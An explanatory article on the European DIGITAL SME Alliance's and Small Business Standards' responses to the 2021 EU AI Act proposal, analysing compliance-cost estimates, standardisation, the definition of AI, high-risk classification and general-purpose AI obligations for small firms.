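# The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's response to the 2021 AI Act proposal

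## The Alliance, the proposal and the statements of 2021 and 2022

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance is a Brussels association that represents small and medium-sized technology firms to the institutions of the European Union (EU). In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act to govern AI in all 27 member states. The Alliance welcomed the proposal the day it came out. Within six months it warned that the proposal could drive small firms out of the market, and in October 2022 it presented an open letter with seven requests to members of the European Parliament. The Alliance never opposed having a law, but it objected to the burden this one would put on small firms and to the influence large firms would have over the technical standards supporting it.

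### The Alliance and its focus group

The EU defines an SME as a firm with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or assets of at most €43 million. The Alliance represents such firms indirectly, because its members are associations and business clusters. In slides from 2020, Annika Linck, who ran the Alliance's policy work on AI, gave the membership as 30 organisations representing more than 20,000 firms. These firms sell business software, advise on IT, provide security, build industrial AI or specialise in data and connected devices. The Alliance was still using the figure of 20,000 in a presentation in spring 2021, but in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, from October 2022, it claimed a network of 45,000. It did not explain the increase in either place. Both figures reflect the reach of the member associations and do not show how many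 firms had a view on the AI Act.

The Alliance launched its focus group on AI on 29 April 2020 with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, according to the Alliance's *"Brussels, we have a lift-off!" The European SME Focus Group on AI*. The group was part of AI Watch, a Commission programme that tracks how AI develops and spreads in Europe. It began with nearly 40 specialists from more than ten EU countries, working in fields from e-health to fashion, who were to meet regularly for three to five years. Hundreds of firms applied. That autumn the organisers announced 60 more places to bring the group to 100 companies, and the Alliance's *Call for SMEs* set a deadline of 16 October. A year later the Alliance advertised the group as having more than 150 members.

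The group's members provided the evidence for the Joint Research Centre's long-term panel study on the adoption of AI. They were also meant to help the Alliance write position papers, and it offered them "visibility, influence, and early insights around AI policy" in return. These two roles fit together a little awkwardly, since one arm of the Commission helped to assemble firms that would later criticise a Commission proposal. This was not improper, but it meant that the Alliance had a channel to the Commission well before there was a draft law. According to the Alliance's *SME Focus Group Artificial Intelligence*, applicants had to show a high level of expertise in AI, so the group's views are those of firms that know the technology well, not of small businesses in general.

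In 2020 the focus group named access to finance, access to data and the search for skilled staff, rather than regulation, as its main barriers. Linck's slides also cite an EU-wide business survey of September 2020, in which 57% of firms named difficulty in hiring, 37% a lack of outside funding and 29% regulatory obstacles.

### The reply to the White Paper

The Commission had opened the debate in February 2020 with a White Paper on AI, which set out options for a future law. The Alliance answered the consultation on it that year and summarised its answer in *Here's how the European Union can make AI work for SMEs*. It demanded a clear definition of AI, a clear method for judging which applications are high-risk, and, before any regulation, an impact assessment that looked at the risks to innovation by small firms. If the Commission still wanted a law after that, the Alliance said, the law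 should address a specific problem and avoid rules that were open to interpretation or required extensive documentation. The Alliance's president, Oliver Grün, argued for stronger "market forces and disruption rather than over-regulating".

Most of the other proposals concerned money and data. They included European data spaces, tax incentives for early-stage projects, common data formats developed by industry, and "AI communicators" to translate academic language for small firms. The Alliance also suggested that the Commission was overlooking another kind of high risk, that a single company with sufficiently advanced AI might gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. It raised the worry about dominant companies again in 2022, by which time this had become one of its main themes.

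The Commission published an impact assessment alongside its proposal in April 2021. This met the third demand, at least formally, and the dispute was then about whether the assessment's figures were right.

### What the Commission proposed

The proposal took the form of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without national laws to carry it out. Its first article, in the text of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), announces bans on certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems, and transparency rules for systems such as those that interact with people or generate content. Together with the systems that the proposal left largely alone, this makes four tiers. Kilian Gross, a Commission official, set them out for national governments in September 2021, in slides headed *Proposal for an Artificial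 Intelligence Act*:

| Tier | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Ban |
| High risk | Recruitment tools, medical devices | Requirements to meet before sale |
| Transparency risk | Bots that could pass for a person | Duty to inform people |
| Minimal or no risk | Most other software | No new obligations |

Nearly all of the Alliance's comments concerned high-risk systems. Under the proposal, a high-risk system could go on the market only if its provider met rules on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The conformity assessment is the check that a system meets these rules.

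The proposal classed an AI system as high-risk if it was a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex II, or a safety component of one, and if those laws already required an outside body to check the product. The listed laws included those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, gas appliances and medical devices. Annex III also listed uses of AI that counted as high-risk in themselves, such as recruitment, credit scoring and migration control. A firm making a component for a surgical device and a firm making software to sort job applications could therefore both be high-risk providers, though they would face different checks.

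A Commission proposal becomes law only when the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on one text. Each first works out its own version. According to a compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2021), the Council presidency asked governments on 12 October 2021 for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 replied. The presidency then redrafted Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III, the part of the proposal that defined AI and what counted as high-risk. The Council adopted its full negotiating position, known as a general approach, on 6 December 2022.

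The Parliament was slower. Its internal market and civil liberties committees shared the file, with Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache as lead members. Their draft report appeared in April 2022 and drew more than 3,000 amendments, according to the European Commission, while other committees delivered opinions until September. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reports that the two lead committees voted 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions, on 11 May 2023. The full Parliament voted in June, and Radel-Cormann (2024), in *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*, dates the political deal between the Parliament and the Council to 9 December 2023. The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, they apply from December 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2028 to regulated products.

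### From welcome to warning

The Alliance published its first statement, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, on 21 April 2021, within hours of the proposal. It praised the Commission's "balanced approach", which would regulate high-risk AI strictly and leave room for experiment in regulatory sandboxes, where firms develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. It explained that providers of high-risk AI would go through "a self-assessment of conformity", with national authorities checking up on them. Stelian Brad, a member of the focus group, promised to keep working with the Commission so that regulation would help small firms take up AI. The Alliance asked for an even stronger focus on innovation and hoped that the rules would not burden small firms, but it raised no objection to the definition of AI, the cost of compliance or the role of standards.

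Four weeks later, on 19 May, the focus group put its questions to Martin Ulbrich, a policy officer in the Commission department responsible for the proposal. *European AI Act* (2021), the Alliance's report of the workshop, already has a section headed "potential pitfalls", which repeats the Commission's estimates of compliance costs without disputing them. Participants also complained that someone could carry out a prohibited practice such as surveillance with software that fell outside the definition of AI. On this point they thought the definition too narrow, although by the autumn the Alliance was calling it "very broad".

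The Alliance's position changed with a paper dated September 2021. The Alliance publicised it in an article titled *European AI Act – Possible risks for innovative European SMEs?* on 12 October, the day the Council presidency sent out its request for comments. The Alliance still called a single set of European rules good news for small companies, but it now described the high-risk regime as complex and costly, and warned that many innovative solutions from small firms "may be pushed out of the market". It added that larger companies dominated the writing of standards, and that the proposal did not make clear who was responsible when one firm built on another's openly available algorithm. It asked for low compliance costs or financial help with them, proper representation in standards bodies, and protection for open development.

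The proposal had not changed between April and October, so the shift probably came from the Alliance having had time to study it. The April statement mentions only self-assessment, which was the rule for most of the uses in Annex III. The October article describes an assessment "with a public body", and gives medical devices and machinery as examples. That is closer to the other route, under which many products need a check by a notified body, an independent organisation, not necessarily public, that a member state has designated for the task. Neither description covers the whole scheme, and a small manufacturer who had read only the April statement would have been unpleasantly surprised by the October article. A change of personnel does not fully explain the shift. The European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *European AI Act, position paper issued by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance*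 thanks seven contributors to the paper, including Brad, who had welcomed the proposal in April.

After a workshop that Tudorache hosted in March 2022, the Alliance published a fact sheet. It introduced the fact sheet in *The AI Act & SMEs*, arguing that a highly regulated and standardised approach may favour larger players because small firms often sell tailor-made software. On 5 October, the Alliance accused large technology companies of trying to keep general-purpose AI, meaning systems on which other firms build their own products, outside the Act.

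The Alliance announced its open letter in the same weeks, on 17 October 2022, according to its *Future Technologies & Artificial Intelligence*. Its *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators* puts the number of signatories at 60 companies and business associations. The letter's requests, which range from mandatory sandboxes to lower fines for small firms, are more constructive than the previous year's warnings, and the Alliance called the Act "a great starting point". It also wrote that SMEs had stated "since the beginning" that the framework did not fit their needs. That claim is defensible if "the beginning" means the 2020 White Paper, when the Alliance warned against over-regulation, but harder to defend if it means the proposal, which the Alliance welcomed in April 2021.

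### The reply from Small Business Standards

In August 2021, Small Business Standards (SBS), an association separate from the Alliance, answered the Commission's consultation on the proposal with an eight-page paper, *SBS reply to the Artificial Intelligence Act consultation* (2021). SBS represents SMEs in the bodies that write technical standards, and the Commission and the European Free Trade Association co-finance it. The reply looks very much like an Alliance paper, though it is more detailed and much blunter than the Alliance's October article.

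The Alliance and Small Business Standards (SBS) were close. In an invitation to a workshop in February 2021, the Alliance had described itself as "the leader of Small Business Standards' ICT approach". The SBS reply states that "DIGITAL SME is providing input" on technical matters, certification, innovation and general remarks, and those four headings cover all of its detailed comments. The wording of the two papers also overlaps. SBS wrote in August that the cost of certification would "likely push SMEs out of the market", and in October the Alliance used almost the same phrase, with "may" in place of "likely". Both objected that the definition would cover statistical models that insurers already used. The open letter of 2022 repeated, nearly word for word, SBS's advice that standards be written "with the active participation of SMEs" and without a "one-size-fits-all" approach. The Alliance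 had already used that last expression in 2020, before either paper existed.

People from the Alliance may well have drafted much of the SBS reply, but it is still SBS's document. SBS says that it consulted its own members, and Small Business Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a press release of 10 September, presents the contents as SBS's own position without mentioning the Alliance. Parts of the reply also go further than the Alliance's October article or the seven requests of the open letter. For instance, SBS wanted SMEs to have at least 40% of the seats in a proposed expert group, and it thought the rules on chatbots and deep fakes far too weak. Demands that appear only in the SBS reply are therefore evidence of what SBS wanted, but not necessarily of what the Alliance wanted.

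It is unclear whether the Alliance also filed a reply in its own name. The consultation closed on 6 August 2021, according to *EU proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a notice from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. The Alliance's position paper is dated September 2021, so the final version cannot have been a reply submitted on time. The Alliance mentioned no filing of its own when it publicised that paper or when it announced the open letter a year later, which is weak evidence that none exists. A search of the Commission's feedback portal, which publishes the replies it receives, could settle the matter.

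## Conformity assessment: what it would cost and who writes the standards

The Alliance warned that small firms might leave the market, largely because of the conformity assessment. The cost of the assessment depends on whether a firm may check its own system or must pay a notified body, and on whether it already has a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

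### Who checks what under Article 43

Article 43 of the Commission's proposal sets a different assessment route for each type of high-risk system. Most of the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and migration control, go through internal control, which means no outside body has to approve the system before it goes on sale. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

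Remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd, is the only use in Annex III that may need an outside assessment. The provider may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt where standards are missing. Otherwise a notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. No harmonised standards for the Act existed in 2021, so providers had to expect the outside assessment.

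Products under the safety laws in Annex II keep the assessment procedure of those laws, and the AI requirements become part of it. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by applying standards. The manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies standards that cover the AI requirements. Every provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, although changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

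The Alliance's October 2021 article was right that high-risk medical devices need an outside check. Its other example, "all machinery products", was too broad, because EU machinery law let manufacturers check most machines themselves, and a machine that needed no outside check was not high-risk under Annex II. The phrase "public body" was also misleading, since public authorities do the checks only in special cases, such as biometric systems for the police and credit scoring by banks.

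The April release, which described self-assessment, was the better guide for a small firm selling recruitment software. But such a firm would still need a quality management system, which was the largest of the disputed costs.

### What the Commission's figures measure

The European Commission took the cost figures in its impact assessment from a study it had ordered. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how long each task under the new rules would take and converted the time into money. They did this for an average AI system, which they assumed would cost €170,000 to develop.

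The estimated costs were €2,763 for data, €4,390 for documentation and €3,627 for information to users, or about €10,800 in total. The Commission deducted roughly a third for things that careful firms do anyway, leaving €6,000 to €7,000. It excluded €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, because a firm has to make its product work with or without a law, and €7,764 for human oversight, because that cost falls on the user. Without any deduction, all five items total €29,277, or 17% of the development cost, so the lowest and highest percentages in the public argument came from the same set of estimates.

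| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| €6,000–7,000 per system | The provider's work on data, documentation and information, after the deduction |
| €3,000–7,500 per product | A notified body's review of the documentation |
| €1,000–2,000 per day | A notified body's first audit of an existing quality management system |
| €29,277 per system (17%) | All five requirements for a firm that meets none of them yet |
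| €193,000–330,050, then €71,400 a year | A new quality management system and its upkeep |

In its May 2021 workshop report, the Alliance correctly gave the first of these figures as the cost of compliance. It described the €170,000 as the price of buying a system, but the Commission meant the cost of developing one. The report also left out the notified body's fee. With that fee, the Commission's estimate was €9,000 to €14,500, before any audit of the quality management system. The summary table in the file of the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, also separates the cost of complying from the cost of proving compliance. The board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave a negative opinion in that file.

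Small Business Standards (SBS) said the Commission had estimated the cost of "the conformity assessment and certification procedure" at €5,000 to €7,000. The impact assessment's chapter on costs has no such figure. SBS probably mixed up two estimates, €6,000–7,000 for compliance and €3,000–7,500 for the notified body.

### Did the Commission count only the audit?

SBS argued that the cost of certification consists of external consultancy, internal work and the audit, and that the Commission had counted only the audit. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the Commission's estimate of €6,000–7,000 is almost entirely the firm's own staff time and excludes the notified body's fee. SBS also complained in the same paper that 17% of AI budgets would go on validation and regulation, but a €7,000 audit would be only about 4% of the cost of a €170,000 system.

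SBS had a better case on consultancy. *The AI Act*, a 2022 study by the consultancy Intellera (Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues), reproduces the cost table behind the €29,277. The table lists "additional legal advice" among the things a firm would have to buy, but the other entries add up to the total, so the advice is priced at zero. Pellegrino and colleagues also point out that the estimate leaves out the risk management system, because the supporting study predated the proposal.

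The Commission's biggest omission was the cost of setting up a quality management system. It counted only the cost of auditing one, because it presumed that firms already had one. It reasoned that makers of products subject to outside checks have such a system, and that nobody would risk buying biometric identification from a firm without one. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that including the setup cost would be "misleading".

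That is a fair answer for medical devices, but not for firms that check themselves. Article 17 of the proposal requires every high-risk provider to have a quality management system, including a recruitment software start-up that no product safety law had ever required to build one. The Commission called its compliance figures a theoretical maximum, but such a start-up's costs could exceed them. SBS misdescribed what the published figure left out, but it was right that the figure could be far too low.

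### The €400,000 firm

The highest estimate came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF (2021). Its analyst Ben Mueller put the cost at more than €30 billion for the European economy by 2025, and at up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product.

That September, CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the supporting study, published a rebuttal, *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). It objected that Mueller had applied the 17% to all investment in AI, when the study assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk. Correcting this alone reduces the €30 billion to roughly €3 billion. CEPS added that the 17% applies only to firms that do not already meet any of the requirements. It also suspected that Mueller had reached €400,000 by adding a year's upkeep to the top of the range for setting up a quality management system,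 a total that only a firm starting from nothing would pay.

Tech Monitor reported that Mueller stood by his number and quoted the study's own range. The same article quotes a response that such a firm would be a "truly exceptional case" and that the estimate came from the medical devices sector. CEPS clearly won the argument about the €30 billion. The argument about small firms depends on how many of them lacked a quality management system, which nobody in the exchange seems to have known.

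Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, still used the figure, but changed "up to" into "at least €400,000". He calculated that this would take 40% of the profit of an average SME with a turnover of €10 million. A firm with that turnover is much larger than the average SME. The impact assessment puts the average value added of an SME at €174,000 a year, and that of a micro-enterprise, a firm with fewer than ten staff, at €69,000. Maintaining a quality management system would alone cost €71,400 a year, more than the average micro-enterprise's value added. Very small firms would either need a much cheaper kind of system or be unable to sell high-risk AI.

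The example below uses illustrative numbers, most of them near the middle of the ranges above. Two firms each sell a face-identification system that cost €170,000 to develop. Neither has a harmonised standard to follow, so both need a notified body.

| Illustrative cost | Firm with a quality system | Firm without one |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,500 | €6,500 |
| Review of documentation | €5,000 | Included below |
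| Three-day audit | €4,500 | Included below |
| New quality system and first assessment | None | €260,000 |
| **Total for the first product** | **€16,000** | **€266,500** |
| Share of development cost | 9% | 157% |

If each firm also spent €10,000 on consultants, the first firm's bill would rise by more than 60% and the second firm's by about 4%. The consultancy costs that SBS found missing from the Commission's figures would therefore add proportionally most to the bills of firms that are already well organised. The second firm would also face the yearly upkeep, which the first already pays, but its bill for the next product would be far smaller.

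### Intellera's model of one firm

The Intellera study tried to work out what an SME would actually pay. Pellegrino and colleagues modelled a single AI provider with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million, 15% of which it spends on research and development. They then calculated its costs in four ways:

| Scenario | Method | Total cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supporting study's cost per system, applied to all revenue | €3,977,779 | 17.3% |
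| 2 | The same, applied to research and development only | €610,947 | 2.7% |
| 3 | Software subscriptions, compliance work and one assessment | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| 3b | Scenario 3 with help from public innovation hubs | €229,444 | 1.0% |

Scenario 1 divides the firm's revenue by €170,000 to get about 136 AI systems, and assigns each one the full €29,277 cost. This overstates the total by treating everything the firm sells as high-risk AI and assuming that the firm meets none of the requirements already. But the scenario also understates the total by including only one conformity assessment, at €16,800, for all 136 systems. The resulting €4 million is therefore not much use as a forecast.

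Pellegrino and colleagues preferred Scenario 3, which consists of €146,400 a year for software, about half of it for the quality management system, plus €138,000 for compliance work and one assessment. They set the cost of compliance work at 4% of the research budget, the midpoint of a range from the evidence they had collected. They admit that nobody has validated the link between research spending and compliance costs. The scenario also leaves out the one-off cost of setting up the infrastructure, which was the subject of much of the dispute.

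Several SMEs reviewed the model, but a firm with 150 employees is near the top of the SME range, and the figure of 1.3% of its revenue is a poor guide for a company of eight people. Pellegrino summarised the results in *The AI Act*, a guest post on the Alliance's website, under a notice that guest articles do not necessarily reflect the Alliance's opinion. The study is therefore not the Alliance's own evidence. It also found the costs in Scenarios 3 and 3b sustainable, which is a milder conclusion than the Alliance's warnings.

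### Why standards affect the price

The Act sets general requirements, such as suitable data and an appropriate level of accuracy, without specifying how to measure them. A harmonised standard turns these into procedures and tests, and a firm that follows it is presumed to comply. Without one, each firm has to interpret the requirements itself and defend its interpretation, probably with paid advice. For biometric systems and some products, whether a firm can do without a notified body also depends on having a standard to follow.

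The Commission therefore listed standards among the things that would help SMEs. SBS and the Alliance agreed that standards could help, but feared that large companies would write them to suit themselves. For instance, a small firm may be unable to run a test that needs a very large dataset, which would be a routine expense for a big firm. SBS wanted the standards to be free of charge and to build on existing ones such as ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management.

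The Alliance's October article and the SBS reply both say that SMEs are under-represented in standards bodies, but neither gives a number. The Alliance's position paper reportedly cites an SME share of about 28% in ETSI, one of the three European standards organisations. Even if correct, this figure is weak evidence, because the work on the Act's standards went to the other two, CEN and CENELEC. A share of members also does not show who drafts the standards. The complaint is still plausible, since companies generally pay for their own experts' time on committees and large ones can spare more people.

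In 2022 the Commission was preparing its standardisation request, the formal order that tells the standards bodies what to write. The Alliance's *AI Standardisation Requests* asks these bodies to avoid prohibitively expensive tests and to report what conformity assessment would cost SMEs and how many SMEs are taking part, at both national and EU level. A longer version, *AI Standardisation Request*, warns against a proliferation of standards and suggests reusing existing ones, such as ISO/IEC 25012 on data quality. It also supports a fund to pay for more SME experts on technical committees.

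These were practical requests, and reports on cost and participation would have supplied numbers that the debate lacked. But the Alliance also stood to gain from them. It proposed that the standards bodies consult SMEs through an SBS working group and the Alliance's own focus group, which would have given both organisations a larger role. The Alliance published the longer statement under its own name, but the text contains the phrase "SBS would therefore like to stress".

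### Late standards and the 2026 deferral

In October 2025, ten months before the first high-risk rules were due to apply, most of the standards did not exist. *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, by the Alliance's secretary general, Sebastiano Toffaletti (2025), counted 15 published standards out of the 45 needed. The Commission had not yet listed any of the 15 in the EU's Official Journal, and a standard gives a presumption of compliance only once it is listed there. Toffaletti asked that enforcement against SMEs begin no earlier than six months after all the standards, sandboxes and guidance were in operation.

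On 19 November the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gives the lack of harmonised standards and delays in appointing national authorities as reasons. The Alliance was one of many commenters, as the Commission's call for evidence that autumn drew 513 responses.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU instead set fixed dates in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026. The rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The regulation's preamble says that delays in preparing standards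 and setting up national authorities risked "a significant increase in implementation costs".

Toffaletti had asked for a delay for SMEs until the tools were ready. Lawmakers gave companies of every size more time, but the rules will apply on the new dates even if some standards are still missing. They also changed the rules on two issues from the 2021 dispute. AI in machinery will now follow requirements in the machinery law rather than the Act's own assessment procedure. All SMEs may now use a simplified quality management system, which previously only micro-enterprises could do.

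## What counts as AI, what counts as high-risk, and who is responsible

Under the proposal, a firm would have to pay for a conformity assessment only if its software counted as AI, the use was high-risk and the firm was the provider. The Alliance and SBS thought the proposal was too broad or too vague on each of these points.

### The definition and the list of techniques

Article 3 of the proposal set two conditions for an AI system. The software had to use at least one technique listed in Annex I, and it had to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influence its surroundings in pursuit of goals set by people. Annex I listed three groups of techniques:

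- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems that apply rules written by specialists;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The condition about outputs excluded little, since a great deal of ordinary business software recommends or predicts something. Whether software counted as AI therefore depended mostly on the list of techniques. The third group on that list went well beyond what people usually call AI, and included optimisation methods such as those used to plan delivery routes.

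The third group prompted the complaint about insurers' statistical models, which the European DIGITAL SME Alliance feared the law would cover "retroactively". The Alliance's page on the 2022 fact sheet stated more firmly that such methods "cannot be considered AI". Small Business Standards (SBS) added the example of credit rating and wrote that these models had been in use for decades "without regulation at all". That was an exaggeration for banks, whose models were already subject to financial supervision. SBS also argued that experts do not agree on what AI is, although it acknowledged in a footnote that the proposal largely followed a definition that OECD member countries had adopted in 2019. SBS mainly objected to the proposal's list of techniques, which the OECD definition does not include.

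Associations that speak for much larger companies, including the big technology firms the Alliance criticised elsewhere, made the same complaint about the definition of AI. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) thought treating "rather 'basic' algorithms" as AI dramatically enlarged the law's scope, and DOT Europe (2021) wanted purely statistical systems left out.

The objection to retroactive rules was weaker. SBS expected that firms would have to certify thousands of running systems in transport, utilities and finance, but Article 83 of the proposal exempted high-risk systems already on the market until their design or purpose changed significantly. Insurance was also a poor example in 2021. Being classed as AI brought almost no duties by itself, and Annex III did not list insurance, so an insurer's pricing model would have been minimal-risk AI. Credit scoring is a better example because Annex III listed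 it in point 5(b).

### Two models, one loan

SBS wrote that "technologically, there is no difference" between a scoring model that uses a random forest and one that uses a linear model. The following example uses invented numbers to show how far this is true.

A bank wants to know how likely an applicant is to default. Logistic regression, a common linear method, adds up weighted facts about the applicant and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose the sum starts at −2, rises by 0.8 for each payment missed in the past year and falls by 0.1 for each year in the current job. For someone with two missed payments and six years in the job:

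sum = −2 + (0.8 × 2) − (0.1 × 6) = −1

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e¹) ≈ 27%

A random forest might instead build 500 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions the computer derives from a random sample of past loans. If 135 of the 500 trees predict a default, the forest's estimate is also 27%. A bank that refuses everyone with an estimate above 20% would turn this applicant down under either method.

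Under the proposal, both models counted as AI, the forest as machine learning and the regression as statistics, and both were high-risk. The bank can explain the refusal more easily with the regression, because a clerk can work out from the weights that it gives 14% with one missed payment instead of two. The forest has no such weights, so the bank has to rerun it with altered data to see what would have changed the result.

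SBS's comparison does little to support its case, because if the two models do the same job, that is a reason to treat them alike, as the proposal did. Deleting the third group from Annex I also might not have excluded logistic regression from the definition of AI, because textbooks commonly class it as supervised machine learning, which was in the first group.

The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), by the Bulgarian member Eva Maydell, proposed a different definition that would have had the same problem. It adopted the OECD wording and called it narrower than the Commission's. But it turned Annex I into a list of techniques that an AI system "can" use, whereas the Commission had required a system to use at least one of them. A scorecard would still have counted as AI, because it is a machine-based system that makes predictions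 for a human purpose.

### Regulating by application

SBS proposed instead to regulate "from the application side", without naming algorithms, so that a system's area of application would determine whether it needed regulation. It pointed out that "non-AI" algorithms had also made decisions on mortgages, loans, insurance and clinical trials for decades.

Taken literally, SBS's proposal would have made the law broader. Annex III already selected systems by use, and Annex I only limited which kinds of software could qualify. Without that limit, the credit-scoring rule would cover the regression, the forest and a spreadsheet of fixed rules.

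That might have been good, given that people at the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's May 2021 workshop worried about surveillance software that fell outside the definition. The same definition governed the bans and the high-risk rules, so narrowing it to spare insurers would also have narrowed the bans. Regulating by use avoids that problem, but it gives small firms no relief unless the list of uses also gets shorter.

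### The high-risk list

Neither SBS nor the European DIGITAL SME Alliance opposed sorting AI by risk, but SBS asked for a shorter list of high-risk uses. It objected that Annex III included many applications that had no direct impact on the public, citizens or customers, or that were common practice. Its only example was credit scoring.

Credit scoring is common practice. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) describes credit scores as produced mainly by traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees. But credit scoring directly affects customers, since a refusal can keep someone from buying a home, and a common practice can still be harmful. SBS named no listed use without a direct impact, so that half of its complaint cannot be assessed.

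The case for keeping such uses on the list applies whatever technique they use. According to Recital 36 of the proposal, hiring systems can affect people's livelihoods and perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, for example against women or people with disabilities. A simple formula can do this too, as the regression above does when it rewards years in the current job, which counts against anyone who has recently returned from caring for a child. A readable formula makes the problem easier to find, but only if somebody looks, and Article 10 would have required providers to examine their data for possible biases.

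The European Central Bank (2021) took a position in between. It agreed that a standard scorecard would have to meet the same requirements as far more complex systems, and proposed an exemption for linear regression, logistic regression and decision trees used on their own. The exemption would apply only if a human supervised the model and the model had a minor impact on the assessment of the person. A scorecard that decides on a loan by itself would fail both conditions. The bank also wanted to postpone the rules for credit scoring until the Commission had adopted common specifications for it.

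SBS did not mention that point 5(b) already exempted systems that "small scale providers" put into service for their own use. This exception would have helped a small lender that scored its own customers, but not a small software firm that sold scoring tools to banks, which is the kind of firm the Alliance represents. The European Central Bank asked for a definition of when the exception applied.

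### Error-free data, and requests for stricter rules

Article 10 also required the data behind a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". SBS called this an academic assumption that reality never meets. The bank in the example would struggle to comply, because some past applicants will have left their income blank. If it drops those applicants, the remaining data are more complete but may be less representative, since people with irregular incomes probably leave it blank more often.

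Others shared SBS's concern. The European Central Bank thought the requirement might need clarifying, and the European Parliament's draft opinion replaced it with a "best-efforts" standard and vetting in line with industry standards. Maydell reasoned that perfect data are not feasible and that promising them could give users a false sense of reliability. Recital 44 of the proposal was already softer and tied data quality to the system's purpose, but a recital cannot override an article. In the final Act, Article 10 requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" in view of that purpose.

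On other points, SBS wanted the law to be stricter. For deepfakes, the proposal required only a disclosure that the content was artificial. SBS considered this "completely insufficient" because a company could hide the notice in its general terms of business. SBS also asked why the ban on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character) mentioned only public authorities and not companies. It objected to a transitional exemption for the EU's own large IT systems in areas such as border control as unfair to SMEs and potentially worrying for citizens.

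Self-interest does not explain the question about social scoring by companies, since a ban would have bound small firms too. The Alliance's October article contains none of these points, so it is safest to attribute them to SBS alone. The final Act extended the social-scoring ban to companies. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with exceptions for general tools that have adequate safeguards. Most other deepfakes still only have to be labelled.

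### Open algorithms and proofs of concept

Many small firms build on algorithms and data that others have published. In its October article, the Alliance asked whether someone who makes an algorithm available to everyone already legally counts as its developer and is therefore responsible for it. It asked the same about a product at the proof-of-concept stage, when a firm is still testing whether an idea works.

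The proposal partly addressed this. A developer who gave a system away could still be its provider, but placing a system on the market meant supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A student who posted an algorithm online would probably not have been a provider, while a company that published one to attract customers might have been. Even then, an algorithm with no particular purpose would not match any use in Annex III. A firm that turned it into recruitment software would be that software's provider. But a small developer had to work this out from several definitions, and the proposal had no explicit exception for open-source work.

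Proofs of concept were a simpler case because the proposal applied only once a product was on the market, as the European Parliament's draft opinion noted. Maydell's explicit exemption for research and development was meant to add legal clarity. The proposal did not cover a demonstration in the firm's own office, but a pilot in which a client used the prototype to reject real job applicants was harder to classify because it could count as putting the system into service.

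The final Act exempts research and development before a system goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency rules.

### General-purpose AI

By 2022 the Alliance was more concerned about large models than about published algorithms. Small firms usually reach such a model through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. They see what comes out but not the training data or the development process. In its statement of October 2022, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance argued that these firms could not meet five of the proposal's requirements:

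| Article | Subject | Why a small firm could not comply, according to the Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | It cannot guarantee how the model's developer managed risks |
| 10 | Data | It has no access to the source data |
| 11 | Technical documentation | It cannot document the whole system |
| 15 | Accuracy and robustness | It cannot ensure that these are built into the model |
| 17 | Quality management | It cannot guarantee the developer's quality management |

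The argument about data is the most convincing, since a firm can't check data it isn't allowed to see. The argument about accuracy is only partly right, because a firm that sells a recruitment tool can test it on sample applications, though it may be unable to repair the model if the tool fails. Article 17 is the weakest example, because it concerned the provider's own procedures, which the firm would need regardless of what the model's developer did.

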